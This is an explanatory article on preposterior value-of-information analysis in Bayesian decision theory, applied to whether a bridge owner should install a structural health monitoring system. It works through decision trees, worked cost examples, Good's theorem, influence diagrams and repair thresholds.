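# Preposterior value-of-information analysis: deciding whether to install a monitoring system

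## Deciding on a monitoring system before there is any data

Preposterior value-of-information analysis is a method of Bayesian decision theory for estimating what a source of data is worth before it has produced any. Structural and mechanical engineers use it mainly to decide whether to buy a monitoring system, which consists of permanently installed sensors and procedures for assessing the condition of a bridge, ship or machine from their readings. For structures, engineers call this structural health monitoring (SHM). The sensors may be accelerometers that record how a bridge vibrates, strain gauges that record how its members stretch, or scales in the roadway that weigh passing lorries.

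The owner has to pay for all this at the start. *Quantifying the benefit of SHM* (Bolognani, Verzobio and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a transport official with a limited budget, who can spend it on strengthening a bridge or on monitoring it. Strengthening raises the load the bridge can carry. Sensors change neither its strength nor its traffic, so their benefit comes later and indirectly, when someone reads the data and then closes, repairs or leaves alone a bridge that they would otherwise have treated differently. *Value of information* (Straub, Chatzi and colleagues, 2017) points out that, for the monitored structure, the value comes entirely from better decisions on repair, retrofitting and replacement, though the lessons learned may also help in designing or managing other structures. According to *Value of Information Analysis with Structural Reliability Methods* (Straub,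 2013), owners often discover only after installation that the benefit does not justify the price.

To estimate the benefit beforehand, an analyst has to work out what the sensors might measure, what the owner would do in response to each possible measurement, and how much money that response would save. The calculation uses a few ideas from probability and decision theory.

### Uncertain condition and expected cost

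Nobody knows the exact condition of a structure in service; a weld deep inside a girder, for example, may be cracked. The analyst therefore lists the possible conditions, such as undamaged, moderately damaged and severely damaged, and gives each a prior probability, which is its probability given what is known before any monitoring data are collected. The analyst bases these priors on deterioration models, past inspections and engineering judgment. Because priors express degrees of belief, two competent engineers with different experience may start from different ones.

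Readings bear on the condition only imperfectly. Damage can change the frequencies at which a bridge vibrates, but so can a change in temperature. The likelihood captures this looseness: it is the probability of each possible reading given the true condition. It runs from condition to reading, whereas the owner needs to go the other way, from a reading to the condition behind it. Bayes' rule makes the reversal:

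P(condition | reading) = P(reading | condition) × P(condition) / P(reading)

The left side is the posterior probability, the reasonable belief after seeing the reading. P(reading) is the overall chance of seeing that reading, which the analyst finds by multiplying likelihood by prior for each condition and adding the products. A reading shifts belief towards the conditions that would have made it likely. If it is about equally likely under every condition, belief hardly changes.

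A small chance of collapse may matter more than a large chance of peeling paint, so decision analysts compare actions by expected cost, which is the cost of each possible outcome times its probability, summed over all outcomes. In Straub's example, a fatigue crack grows under repeated loading in a component with a planned life of 20 years. Failure in the first five years would cost 1.6 million (he names no currency) and has a probability of about 7 in 100,000. Failure in the last five years is much more likely, at 380 in 100,000, but would cost only 360,000, partly because the analysis discounts later costs. Including the two periods in between, the expected cost of doing nothing is about 3,600. An immediate repair would cost 80,000, and even the cheapest repair, in year 15, would cost 16,000, so on present knowledge the owner should leave the component alone.

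Decision theory ranks actions by expected utility, a measure of how strongly the decision-maker prefers one outcome to another. Cost can stand in for utility when the decision-maker is risk-neutral, meaning that each further dollar lost is as bad as the one before. The action with the lowest expected cost then also has the highest expected utility. In an example that Bolognani and colleagues use, a risk-neutral person considers a 1% chance of losing $100 as bad as a certain loss of $1. Many people would rather pay the dollar, which makes them risk-averse. Risk neutrality is probably a fair approximation for an agency with thousands of bridges, but a poor one for the owner of a single ship whose loss would mean bankruptcy.

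The substitution also assumes that someone has valued deaths, injuries and traffic delays in money, on the same scale as repairs. For a risk-averse owner, the procedure is the same, with utilities in place of costs, but the result is harder to interpret. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the expected gain in utility from a piece of information from the highest price the decision-maker should pay for it. The two measures coincide for a risk-neutral person, but when attitude to risk is important, the paper advises against using the expected gain in utility to compare information between decision problems.

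### Prior, posterior and preposterior analysis

A driver with an ageing car battery is about to set out on a long journey. A new battery costs $100, and a breakdown would cost $400. Suppose that 20 of every 100 batteries of this age are weak and will fail on such a trip, and the other 80 are sound. A garage's tester flags 18 of the 20 weak batteries, but also 8 of the 80 sound ones.

A prior analysis uses only what is already known. Replacing the battery costs $100, and leaving it costs $80 on average because there is a one-in-five chance of a $400 breakdown, so the driver leaves it.

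A posterior analysis starts from a particular test result, such as the tester flagging the battery. The tester would flag 26 out of 100 batteries, and 18 of those would be weak, so a flag raises the chance that the battery is weak from 20% to 69%. Leaving it would then cost $277 on average, and the driver should replace it. If the battery had passed, the chance that it was weak would have dropped to 2 in 74, and the expected cost of leaving it would have dropped to about $11.

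A preposterior analysis is done before the driver decides whether to pay for the test. The driver carries out both posterior analyses in advance and weights them by how often each result occurs. Among 100 drivers who follow the tester, 26 buy a new battery, for $2,600, and two still break down, for $800. That comes to $34 a driver, against $80 without the test. The $46 difference is the value of information, which is the expected cost of the best decision without the data minus the expected cost when the decision can depend on the data. The test is worth buying if its price is below $46.

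The $46 is an average that already allows for the tester's mistakes, including those that lead eight drivers to replace a sound battery. The 74 drivers whose batteries pass pay for the test even though it doesn't change what they do. Bolognani and colleagues similarly point out that, in monitoring, the value an owner anticipates may differ a good deal from the value the data turn out to have.

A bridge owner considering sensors is in the same position as the driver outside the garage considering the battery tester. A posterior analysis cannot settle whether to buy the sensors, because it requires a reading and there are no readings until the sensors are installed. A prior analysis shows only how to manage the bridge without them.

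### From business statistics to bridges

The idea of measuring how much an experimenter learns from an experiment goes back at least to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School turned it into a full method for decisions in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000), which was meant to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable in the economic analysis of sampling problems. Schlaifer had trained as a scholar of classical Greek, as Raiffa (2002) recalls in *Decision Analysis*, and took over the school's statistics teaching when its only statistician retired. He read the standard works and decided that their approach was wrong, because a manager needs to study uncertainty and decision together.

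The book analyzes decisions using a tree with four moves. The decision-maker chooses an experiment, chance produces a result, the decision-maker chooses a final action, and chance reveals the true state. Most statisticians of the time refused to assign probabilities to the second and fourth moves, because doing so requires a prior that rests partly on judgment. Raiffa and Schlaifer accepted the prior, used Bayes' rule to obtain both sets of probabilities from it, and could therefore calculate whether an experiment was worth its cost. In *The Early Statistical Years*, an interview with Fienberg (2008), Raiffa explains that Schlaifer coined "pre-posterior" for the probability distribution, before sampling, of an average that the sample will later revise.

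Ronald Howard of Stanford University set out the economic side in "Information Value Theory" (1966). Communication theory already had a measure of information, entropy, but it depends only on the probabilities of events, not on whether they would be trivial or ruinous. Howard argued that a theory of information for decision-makers had to include the consequences. In his example, a contractor bids for a job without knowing the lowest rival bid, and Howard calculated what the contractor should pay a clairvoyant to reveal it. That sum, the value of perfect information, is the most that any fallible source could be worth on the same question.

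Jack Benjamin and Allin Cornell brought preposterior analysis into civil engineering with their 1970 textbook *Probability, Statistics, and Decision for Civil Engineers*. In 1973 Wilson Tang showed how to update a probabilistic model of flaws with inspection results, which Straub credits as one of the first uses on deteriorating structures. Work on when to inspect aircraft and offshore platforms for fatigue cracks followed in the 1970s and 1980s, and Straub counts it among the earliest industrial attempts to optimise information collection with Bayesian decision analysis. Documented practical uses on offshore structures date from the early 1990s and include a 1992 inspection plan for the Tyra gas field in the North Sea. Inspection planning suited the method because, according to Straub and colleagues, the problems had limited complexity and good models were available.

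An inspection happens once, on a chosen date, whereas a monitoring system delivers data for years and may inform many decisions. Researchers in structural health monitoring came to the method late, and the first paper that Bolognani and colleagues could find in their field dates from 2009. In *Assessing the value of information for long-term structural health monitoring*, Pozzi and Der Kiureghian (2011) observed that most studies examined the accuracy of sensor information and left out economic criteria. They instead judged a system by its ability to guide the operator to the best decision. In a companion paper, *Computation of Lifetime Value of Information for Monitoring Systems*, they applied this principle to earthquake risk, taking the value of a system to be the expected loss from managing a structure without it minus the expected loss with it.

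In a 2014 paper in *Structural Safety*, Straub connected this calculation with structural reliability methods, which engineers had developed to compute very small probabilities of failure from detailed physical models. Earlier efficient algorithms for the value of information came mostly from machine learning, where the probabilistic links between variables are typically given. For a bridge, the analyst usually has a mechanical model instead, and Straub showed how to use it directly.

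From 2014 to 2019, the European Cooperation in Science and Technology programme funded COST Action TU1402, an international research network on quantifying the value of structural health monitoring. The network included researchers, companies, infrastructure owners and public authorities from 29 European countries, China, the United States and Australia. Its main contribution was to standardise the analysis and bring it closer to practice. It wrote separate guides for operators, scientists and practising engineers, and the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, which had initiated the project, published background documentation, *Quantifying the Value of Structural Health Information for Decision Support* (Thöns, 2020). A later overview, *On information value and decision analyses* (Thöns, Caprani and colleagues, 2025), optimises the choice of what data to collect together with the choice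 of physical measures, such as repairs.

### A value for a stated decision

The method calculates how much money a monitoring system is worth for a particular decision. Before the calculation can start, Thöns requires a decision scenario that models the structure and the monitoring system and specifies the owner's possible actions, the objective, and the time period. The same strain gauges can therefore have different values in different scenarios. On an old bridge, they may help the owner decide whether to extend its service life. On a prototype, they may allow a lighter design for later copies, and on a structure with a known crack, they may give warning in time to reduce the load. They are worth nothing for managing a bridge if the owner has already contracted to demolish it next spring and would keep it open until then whatever the gauges showed.

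The analysis therefore does not rate sensors by the amount or precision of the data they collect. Thöns notes that information can be irrelevant, incorrect or late as well as imprecise. Straub and colleagues illustrate the limits of precision with a simple model in which retrofitting a structure costs 1 unit and its failure costs 100. Knowing the structure's true condition at the time of the decision would be worth 0.175 units. A system that looks for damage through changes in vibration is worth 0.023 units, or 13% of that. Measuring the vibration without error would raise this to only 35%, because vibration in the model is an unreliable sign of damage. To recover more of the value, Straub and colleagues suggest looking for additional signs of damage and for systems that can measure them.

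## The decision tree and the expected cost with and without monitoring

A decision tree shows the choices an owner faces and the events that may follow, with each possible sequence drawn as its own path from left to right. Squares mark the owner's choices, and circles mark chance events. Thöns marks the cost or benefit at the end of each path with a diamond.

Suppose the owner of a small road bridge suspects that one girder is cracked and, from past inspections, puts the probability of damage at 0.10. A repair costs 50 (all amounts in this example are in thousands of euros) and leaves the girder sound. Leaving a damaged girder alone costs 400 in expectation, perhaps because there is a one-in-ten chance of a failure that would cost 4,000. Leaving a sound girder alone costs nothing. A supplier offers a monitoring system that, after some months of measurement, either sounds an alarm or stays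 silent. The alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if the girder is damaged and 0.1 if it is sound. The owner then decides, once, whether to repair.

### Drawing the tree

The tree starts at the far left with a square that has two branches, "install" and "do not install". The install branch leads to a circle, where the alarm either sounds or does not. Each of those branches leads to a square, where the owner repairs the girder or leaves it alone. Each action leads to another circle, where the girder turns out to be damaged or undamaged, and each of those branches ends in a cost. This half of the tree has eight end points. The "do not install" half has only four, because it leads straight to the choice between repairing and leaving alone, followed by the true condition and the cost.

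The tree follows the order in which the owner learns things. Any crack existed before the owner bought a sensor, but the girder's condition comes last in the tree because the owner has to act without having seen it. The two halves of the tree have the same actions, possible conditions and repair costs, but differ in what the owner knows when choosing. With the system installed, the owner chooses after learning whether the alarm has sounded, and can repair in one case and not in the other. Without it, the owner has to make the same choice whether the girder is damaged or sound.

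The order also determines which probabilities the analyst needs. The supplier's figures of 0.9 and 0.1 are likelihoods, but in the tree the alarm comes before the condition. The analyst therefore applies Bayes' rule, starting with the overall probability of an alarm:

P(alarm) = 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.18

P(damage | alarm) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5

P(damage | no alarm) = 0.01 / 0.82 = 0.0122

The system classifies nine in ten girders correctly, but half of its alarms are false because sound girders are nine times as common as damaged ones.

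### Solving it from right to left

The analyst works through the tree from right to left. At each circle, they average the costs of the branches, weighted by their probabilities. At each square, they keep only the cheapest branch. This procedure, called backward induction, has to start at the end because the cost of an early choice depends on what the owner would do later. For example, the expected cost of installing the system depends on how the owner would respond to an alarm.

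| What the owner knows | Probability of damage | Expected cost of leaving alone | Cost of repair | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 0.10 | 40 | 50 | Leave alone |
| Alarm | 0.5 | 200 | 50 | Repair |
| No alarm | 0.0122 | 4.9 | 50 | Leave alone |

Without monitoring, the owner's best choice is to leave the girder alone, at an expected cost of 40. With monitoring, the owner pays 50 in the 18% of cases with an alarm and 4.9 on average in the other 82%, for an expected cost of 9 + 4 = 13. This figure does not yet include the price of the system.

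If 100 owners in the same position all install the system, nine repair a damaged girder and nine repair a sound one, at a total cost of 900. One has a damaged girder that the system misses, at an expected cost of 400. The total is 1,300, or 13 per owner.

### The formula and the price of the system

The value of information (VoI) is the difference between the two expected costs, 40 − 13 = 27. In the notation that Kamariotis, Chatzi and Straub (2022), in *A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring*, also use, the general formula is:

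VoI = min over a of E[C(a, X)] − E over Z of (min over a of E[C(a, X) given Z])

Here a is the maintenance action, X is the true condition, which is uncertain, and C(a, X) is the cost of taking action a when the condition is X. Z stands for the data, which are also uncertain before installation. E means the expected value, and "min over a" means that the owner takes the action with the lowest expected cost. In the first term, the owner chooses one action after averaging its cost over the possible conditions, weighted by their prior probabilities. In the second, the owner chooses an action separately for each possible set of data, and the inner E uses the posterior probabilities of the conditions given those data. "E over Z" then averages the resulting minimum costs over all possible sets of data, weighting each set by its probability.

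Straub gets the same number with a different calculation, which makes it easier to see where the value arises. For each possible reading, he compares the best action with the action the owner would have taken without data, using the updated probabilities for both. After an alarm, leaving the girder alone would cost 200 and repairing it costs 50, so the alarm saves 150. Without an alarm, monitoring saves nothing, because the owner would have left the girder alone anyway. The probability of an alarm is 0.18, so the average saving is 0.18 × 150 = 27. Straub calls the saving after a particular reading the conditional value of information. He considers it uninteresting in itself, since the owner should simply act on the updated probabilities once the reading is known.

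To decide whether to buy, the owner subtracts the whole-life cost of the system:

Net value = VoI − cost of the monitoring system

A system costing 15 has a net value of 12. It would lower the owner's total expected cost from 40 to 28, so it is worth buying. An equally accurate system costing 30 has a net value of −3 and would raise the total to 43. Straub and colleagues warn that the purchase price of the hardware is only part of a system's cost. Sensors often wear out before the structure does and can need a lot of maintenance, and someone has to analyse and interpret the data.

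The analyst can subtract the price of monitoring at the end only if that price adds to the other costs, as Straub assumes in his version of the tree. Raiffa and Schlaifer cover this additive case in a separate part of their book. Subtracting at the end can fail for a risk-averse owner, because having already spent 15 on sensors may make a later loss of 4,000 harder to bear. The analyst then has to add the price to the cost at every end point of the install branch, convert the totals to utilities and solve the tree again.

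When several systems are on offer, the owner should choose the one with the largest net value, if that value is positive. The ratio of value to cost, which is 2.3 in the vibration example from Straub and colleagues, can favor a different system. The bridge owner's system is worth 27 and costs 15, so its net value is 12 and its ratio is 1.8. A cruder device worth 6 and costing 2 would have a higher ratio, 3, but a net value of only 4. Ratios become useful when a fixed budget has to cover many bridges.

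In *Value of Information Analysis in Structural Safety*, Konakli and Faber (2014) used the net value to decide how many of a system's three components to inspect. An error-free inspection of strength cost 1 unit per component. The net value was positive only if the components' strengths were highly correlated, so that measuring one also gave information about the others. In that case, it was best to inspect one component of a parallel system, in which the components share the load and the others can carry it if one fails, and two components of a series system, which fails as soon as any component does.

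### What the owner would know anyway

The first term of the formula assumes that an owner without a monitoring system gets no new data. Kamariotis and colleagues object that this is seldom true, since most operators have their structures inspected from time to time. They therefore replace the first term with the expected cost of managing the structure with visual inspections alone, and the second with the expected cost with both inspections and monitoring. The no-installation half of the tree then also has a data circle, for the inspection results.

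Information the owner will get anyway can greatly change the alarm's value. Suppose an inspector is already due to visit the bridge, and such inspections find half of all damaged girders and never condemn a sound one. Among 100 such bridges, the inspector finds five damaged girders, which the owners repair for 250, and misses five more, at an expected cost of 2,000. The average cost per bridge is 22.5, compared with 40 without an inspection. If the inspector's errors are unrelated to the alarm's, adding the alarm reduces this to 11.25. The alarm is then worth 11.25 rather than 27, so a price of 15 is too high. The inspector's fee makes no difference, because the owner pays it either way.

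### Perfect information as an upper limit

Now suppose, for the original bridge with no inspector, that a flawless system could reveal the true condition of the girder. The owner would repair in the 10% of cases with damage and do nothing in the rest, at an expected cost of 0.10 × 50 = 5. The value of perfect information is therefore 40 − 5 = 35. In symbols:

Value of perfect information = min over a of E[C(a, X)] − E[min over a of C(a, X)]

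The alarm saves 27 of the possible 35. Repairs to sound girders account for 4.5 of the shortfall of 8. The other 3.5 comes from missed damage, which happens in 1% of cases and costs 400 instead of the 50 for a timely repair.

The calculation needs no model of the sensors, so it is a quick first test. No system for monitoring the girder's condition can be worth more than 35, so the owner can turn down a quotation of 40 without asking how accurate the system is. Straub applies the test to the fatigue crack described earlier, where the best plan was to do nothing, at an expected cost of about 3,600. If the owner knew in which five-year period the component would fail, they could replace it at the start of that period, and otherwise leave it alone. That knowledge would be worth about 3,450, so a monitoring system that costs more than this is not worth installing.

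The limit depends on what the data would reveal. Straub's figure is based on knowing when the component will fail, which no sensor could detect because failure depends partly on future loads. The 35 for the road bridge is based on knowing only the girder's present condition. If damage leads to failure one time in ten, someone who could foresee failure would repair in only 1% of cases, at an expected cost of 0.5, and the information would be worth 39.5. Straub and colleagues use the term partial perfect information for exact knowledge of the present condition when future condition and loads remain uncertain. This gives a tighter and therefore more useful limit for a monitoring system. Konakli and Faber add that the values of knowing each uncertain quantity perfectly do not generally add up to the value of knowing them all.

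Both the value of information and its upper limit depend on the list of actions. Straub notes that an action may be the best one under uncertainty even though it would never be the best if the condition were certain. For example, suppose a weight limit on the bridge costs 15 in diverted traffic and reduces the expected cost of damage from 400 to 100. Repair is cheaper than the weight limit if the girder is known to be damaged, and doing nothing is cheaper if it is known to be sound. At a damage probability of 0.10, however, the weight limit has an expected cost of 15 + 10 = 25, which is lower than that of either alternative. With monitoring, the owner would still repair after an alarm and do nothing otherwise, at an expected cost of 13. Including the weight limit therefore reduces the value of the alarm from 27 to 12 and the value of perfect information from 35 to 20. An analysis that omits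 a cheap precaution like this one will overstate the value of the sensors.

### Why the value cannot be negative

An owner who has data can always ignore it and do what they would have done without it. Data therefore cannot raise the expected cost of the best decision, excluding the price of the data. To prove this, let a₀ be the best action without data.

1. For any particular data z, the best action given z costs no more in expectation than a₀ does: min over a of E[C(a, X) given z] ≤ E[C(a₀, X) given z].
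2. Averaging both sides over all possible data preserves the inequality. On the right, the average of the updated expected costs of a₀ is simply its expected cost today, E[C(a₀, X)].
3. Since a₀ is the best action without data, E[C(a₀, X)] equals min over a of E[C(a, X)], the first term of the VoI formula. The second term is therefore no larger than the first, and VoI ≥ 0.

The alarm example illustrates the second step. An owner who installs the system but leaves the girder alone whatever the reading has an expected cost of 200 after an alarm and 4.88 after silence. The average is 0.18 × 200 + 0.82 × 4.88 = 40, the same as without the system. The value of the information is zero if a₀ remains a best action after every possible reading, and positive otherwise. A similar argument proves the upper limit, because an owner who knows the true condition can do at least as well as one who has only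 a reading related to it.

The proof is older than its use in engineering. Philosophers usually credit it to a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good, though Leonard Savage had proved a form of it in 1954. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found a version in two unpublished pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) points to another forerunner, from 1931.

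Ramsey's version includes a drawing that is easy to adapt to the bridge by plotting the expected cost of the best action against the probability of damage. The graph rises from zero to 50 at a probability of 0.125, where repairing the bridge and leaving it alone have the same expected cost, and is flat from there on. At the prior probability of 0.10, the expected cost is 40. The alarm system will either lower the owner's probability of damage to 0.0122 or raise it to 0.5. A straight line between those two points on the graph has a height of 13 at 0.10, and the gap of 27 between the line and the graph is the value of information. Because the graph only bends downwards, a straight line between two of its points never lies above it.

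### What the proof assumes

Skyrms lists the assumptions behind the theorem, and some of them can fail on a real structure. One is that collecting the data changes neither the condition nor the available actions. He illustrates it with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. A load test that widens a crack would break this assumption, as would a monitoring period long enough for a cheap repair to become an expensive one. The analyst can include these effects by entering the worse condition or the higher price on the install branch, but the calculated value of information may then be negative.

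The proof also assumes that the decision-maker expects to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a "compulsive loser" who learns correctly from an experiment and then picks the worst option. A bridge owner who repaired only when the alarm was silent would face an expected cost of 77 and would do better without the system. The proof further assumes that the same person, with the same costs and beliefs, both values the data and acts on them. When one party pays for the sensors and another decides on repairs, the value to the party who pays can be negative.

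This assumption includes consistency over time, meaning that the owner's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold later, as it does here (0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.0122 = 0.10). Skyrms shows that, if a condition of this kind holds, the theorem also covers an experience that establishes no definite fact and only makes a proposition more probable, such as an engineer's impression from looking over vibration records that something has changed.

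Good's theorem also depends on which version of expected utility theory is used. The VoI formula follows Savage, who separates actions from states of the world, so choosing to repair does not itself count as evidence about the crack. In Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory, an action's value depends on what it would indicate about the world as well as what it would cause, and Skyrms shows that a person following this theory can prefer to refuse free information. His example is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expects the player to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. A follower of Jeffrey would take only the closed box. They would refuse a free look inside, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty. Maintenance decisions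 rarely have this structure, because the owner decides to repair in response to evidence about the girder that the analysis has already counted.

Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem concerns expected cost according to the owner's probabilities, so it does not protect an owner whose model is wrong. Suppose the owner believes that the alarm goes off for 10% of sound girders, but vibration from a nearby railway actually sets it off for 80% of them. An owner who trusts the alarm will then repair 72 sound girders in every 100 bridges, and the average cost will be 44.5, more than the 40 for leaving every girder alone.

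### Two routes to the same answer

Raiffa and Schlaifer open their book with the two basic modes of analysis, the extensive form and the normal form. The extensive form is the right-to-left procedure already described, in which the analyst finds the best action for each possible outcome of the monitoring.

In the normal form, the analyst compares policies, each of which fixes in advance what the owner will do after every possible outcome. With two outcomes and two actions, there are four policies. Thöns describes averaging first over the data that each true condition might produce, and then over the conditions.

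| Policy | Expected cost if damaged | Expected cost if sound | Overall expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 400 | 0 | 40 |
| Always repair | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Repair only after an alarm | 85 | 5 | 13 |
| Repair only after silence | 365 | 45 | 77 |

Under the third policy, a damaged girder triggers the alarm with probability 0.9, and the owner pays 50. With probability 0.1 there is no alarm, and the expected cost is 400. The average cost for a damaged girder is 45 + 40 = 85. A sound girder triggers a needless repair one time in ten, so its average cost is 5. Weighting 85 by 0.10 and 5 by 0.90 gives an expected cost of 13, the same as before.

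The two routes must agree because what the owner does after an alarm has no effect on the cost after silence. The analyst can therefore find the best policy by choosing the best action for each outcome separately. The normal form also shows why the value cannot be negative. "Never repair" and "always repair", the only options without monitoring, remain available with it, and adding more policies cannot raise the lowest expected cost.

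The normal form uses the supplier's likelihoods directly, without Bayes' rule, and the prior comes in only at the last step. Two engineers who disagree about the probability of damage can therefore share the middle two columns of the table and weight them differently. The drawback is that with three possible actions and ten possible readings, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies to evaluate, whereas in the extensive form the analyst only has to compare three actions for each of the ten readings.

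The normal form becomes more attractive when the owner must decide repeatedly over the life of a structure, because the tree then grows exponentially. Straub and colleagues prefer it for such problems. In practice, analysts usually restrict the search to a family of simple policies, such as repairing whenever the probability of failure exceeds a fixed limit. The result is the best policy in that family, but a better one may exist outside it.

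### The influence diagram

The small tree for the bridge already has twelve end points, and it would have 44 if the system reported ten levels of vibration instead of an alarm or silence. An influence diagram represents the same problem with one symbol for each decision, uncertain quantity and cost, however many values each can take. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) presents it as a formal description that computers can process and that people with little technical knowledge can easily understand. Before a journal published the paper, readers had to track down a technical report from 1981, according to *From the Guest Editor* (Horvitz, 2005).

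The diagram for the bridge has six symbols, arranged in the same way as in Straub's general version. Squares stand for the decisions to install and to repair, circles for the girder's condition and the monitoring outcome, and diamonds for the price of the system and the cost of repair or damage. Arrows show what depends on what:

- The condition and the decision to install both have arrows to the monitoring outcome. The outcome can be "alarm", "silence" or, if the owner has not installed the system, "no reading".
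- The monitoring outcome has an arrow to the repair decision. An arrow into a square means that the owner knows this quantity when making the choice.
- The condition and the repair decision have arrows to the cost of repair or damage, and the decision to install has an arrow to the price of the system.

The symbol for the condition has a table of the prior probabilities, 0.10 and 0.90, and the symbol for the monitoring outcome has a table of the likelihoods. The arrow runs from the condition to the monitoring outcome because the crack affects the sensors. Straub and colleagues acknowledge that this may look backwards, since the owner reasons from the alarm to the crack, but they warn that diagrams that ignore the direction of cause and effect are likely to lead to modelling errors. Software can reverse the probabilities with Bayes' rule when it solves the diagram.

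An analyst can calculate the expected cost in each case by changing a single arrow. With the system installed and an arrow from the monitoring outcome to the repair decision, the expected cost is 13, excluding the price of the system. If that arrow is deleted, the owner acts without data and the cost returns to 40. Adding an arrow from the condition to the repair decision gives the owner perfect information, and the cost drops to 5. Straub and colleagues used this last method to calculate the upper limit in their vibration example.

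They recommend influence diagrams mainly because a real analysis needs several kinds of expert. Their diagram for a monitored bridge has separate symbols for the loads, the condition of the structure, its performance, the quantities the sensors measure and the owner's possible actions. A corrosion specialist can supply one table and a sensor engineer another, and the diagram shows how the tables fit together. The diagram shortens the description of the problem much more than the calculation, which in general still grows exponentially with the number of time periods.

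## When monitoring data would change a decision, and when it would not

The bridge alarm is worth 27 only because, when it sounds, the owner repairs a girder they would otherwise have left alone. Whether a reading can change the plan depends on the probability of damage before the reading, how far the reading shifts it, and what each action costs.

### The repair threshold

Let p be the probability that the girder is damaged. Leaving it alone costs 400p in expectation, and repairing it costs 50. The two are equal when 400p = 50, which gives

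p = 50/400 = 0.125

This is the repair threshold, the probability of damage above which repair is cheaper in expectation than leaving the girder alone. Data has value only if at least one possible reading moves the probability across the threshold. An alarm does this by raising the probability from the prior of 0.10 to 0.5. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to 0.0122 and the existing plan doesn't change.

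Even if a system reported a hundred levels of vibration, the owner would sort girders into only two groups, those to repair and those to leave alone. Straub and colleagues chose a yes-or-no output for their vibration example partly because a more detailed output would still have to lead to one of a few actions. Extra detail helps only when it separates cases that call for different actions. More actions create more thresholds. For example, if the owner can also impose the weight limit described earlier, it is best to leave the girder alone below 0.05, limit the weight between 0.05 and 0.35, and repair above 0.35.

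### The same alarm on different bridges

Suppose the owner considers the same alarm for several bridges that differ only in the prior probability of damage.

| Prior | After an alarm | After silence | Value of the alarm | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.006 | 11 | 17.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.012 | 27 | 35 |
| 0.125 | 0.56 | 0.016 | 35 | 43.75 |
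| 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.045 | 21 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0 | 15 |

The limits of the useful range are easiest to find with odds, the probability of damage divided by the probability of no damage. At the repair threshold, the odds are 0.125/0.875 = 1/7. An alarm multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so it can reach the threshold only if the prior odds are at least 1/63, a probability of 1/64 (about 1.6%). Silence divides the odds by 9, so it can bring them below the threshold only if the prior odds are less than 9/7, a probability of 9/16 (about 56%). Outside these limits, the owner would make the same decision whether or not the alarm sounded.

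Between 1/64 and the threshold, the value is 320p − 5, which comes from alarms that prompt a repair. Between the threshold and 9/16, it is 45 − 80p, which comes from avoiding a needless repair when there is no alarm. The value peaks at 35 at the threshold, where the owner has no reason to prefer either action.

An owner with many bridges and a few monitoring systems should therefore install them where the decision whether to repair is close. A nearly new bridge is a poor candidate, and so is one in such bad condition that the owner will repair it anyway, even though sensors there would be the most likely to find damage.

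Costs matter in the same way because they move the threshold. At a prior of 0.10, the alarm is worthless if a repair costs less than 4.9, since the owner would repair even after silence, or more than 200, since they would not repair even after an alarm. Sensors are worth more on structures whose failure would be more expensive, but only up to a point. If the expected cost of leaving a damaged girder alone rises from 400 to 500, the alarm's value rises from 27 to 36. Above 500 the value falls, and at 4,100 it reaches zero because the 1.2% chance of damage that remains after silence is then enough to justify a repair.

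### How accurate the alarm has to be

Suppose a second supplier offers a cheaper system for the original bridge. Its alarm goes off with probability 0.5 if the girder is damaged and 0.4 if it is undamaged. The readings carry some information, because an alarm is more likely when there is damage. But an alarm raises the probability of damage only from 0.10 to 0.122, and silence lowers it to 0.085. Both are below the 0.125 threshold for acting, so the owner would leave the girder alone either way and the system is worth nothing.

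At this prior, any alarm that is more likely to sound for a damaged girder than for a sound one has the value

VoI = 35d − 45f, or zero if that is negative

where d is the probability of detecting damage and f is the probability of a false alarm. The 35 is the 10% chance of damage times the 350 that a timely repair saves. The 45 is the 90% chance of a sound girder times the 50 that a needless repair costs. The first supplier's system scores 31.5 − 4.5 = 27. The cheaper one scores 17.5 − 18, which is just below zero.

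*Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) reports a similar cut-off for a machine that an operator can repair at any of six stages. A sensor that was wrong more than 30% of the time was practically worthless unless the operator could also pay for a diagnostic action that made the measurement more accurate.

Suppliers can usually trade detection against false alarms by changing the alarm threshold. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) therefore warns that two methods' detection capabilities can be compared only at the same false-alarm probability. *An Edge-Computing Reference Architecture for Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) gives owners curves of both error rates for a range of thresholds. At the threshold in use, its detector raised 23 false alarms in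 4,136 measurement periods on a bridge whose condition had not changed.

The owner can use the formula to choose the best combination available on such a curve. At a prior of 0.10, a lower alarm level is worthwhile if each extra percentage point of false alarms brings more than 45/35 = 1.29 extra points of detection. At a prior of 0.05, it has to bring more than 2.71. The best level therefore depends on how strongly the owner already suspects damage, and it should change as that suspicion does. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) applies this by repeating the preposterior analysis each time new data arrives. Keeping the original warning level after damage had occurred would cost the owner more than necessary.

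### When one sensor is better for every decision

*Comparison of Experiments*, by the statistician David Blackwell (1951), examined when one source of data is more informative than another, meaning that it is at least as good for every decision problem. Blackwell credited this definition to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. When one sensor is more informative than another in this sense, we can rank them without specifying a bridge or a repair cost.

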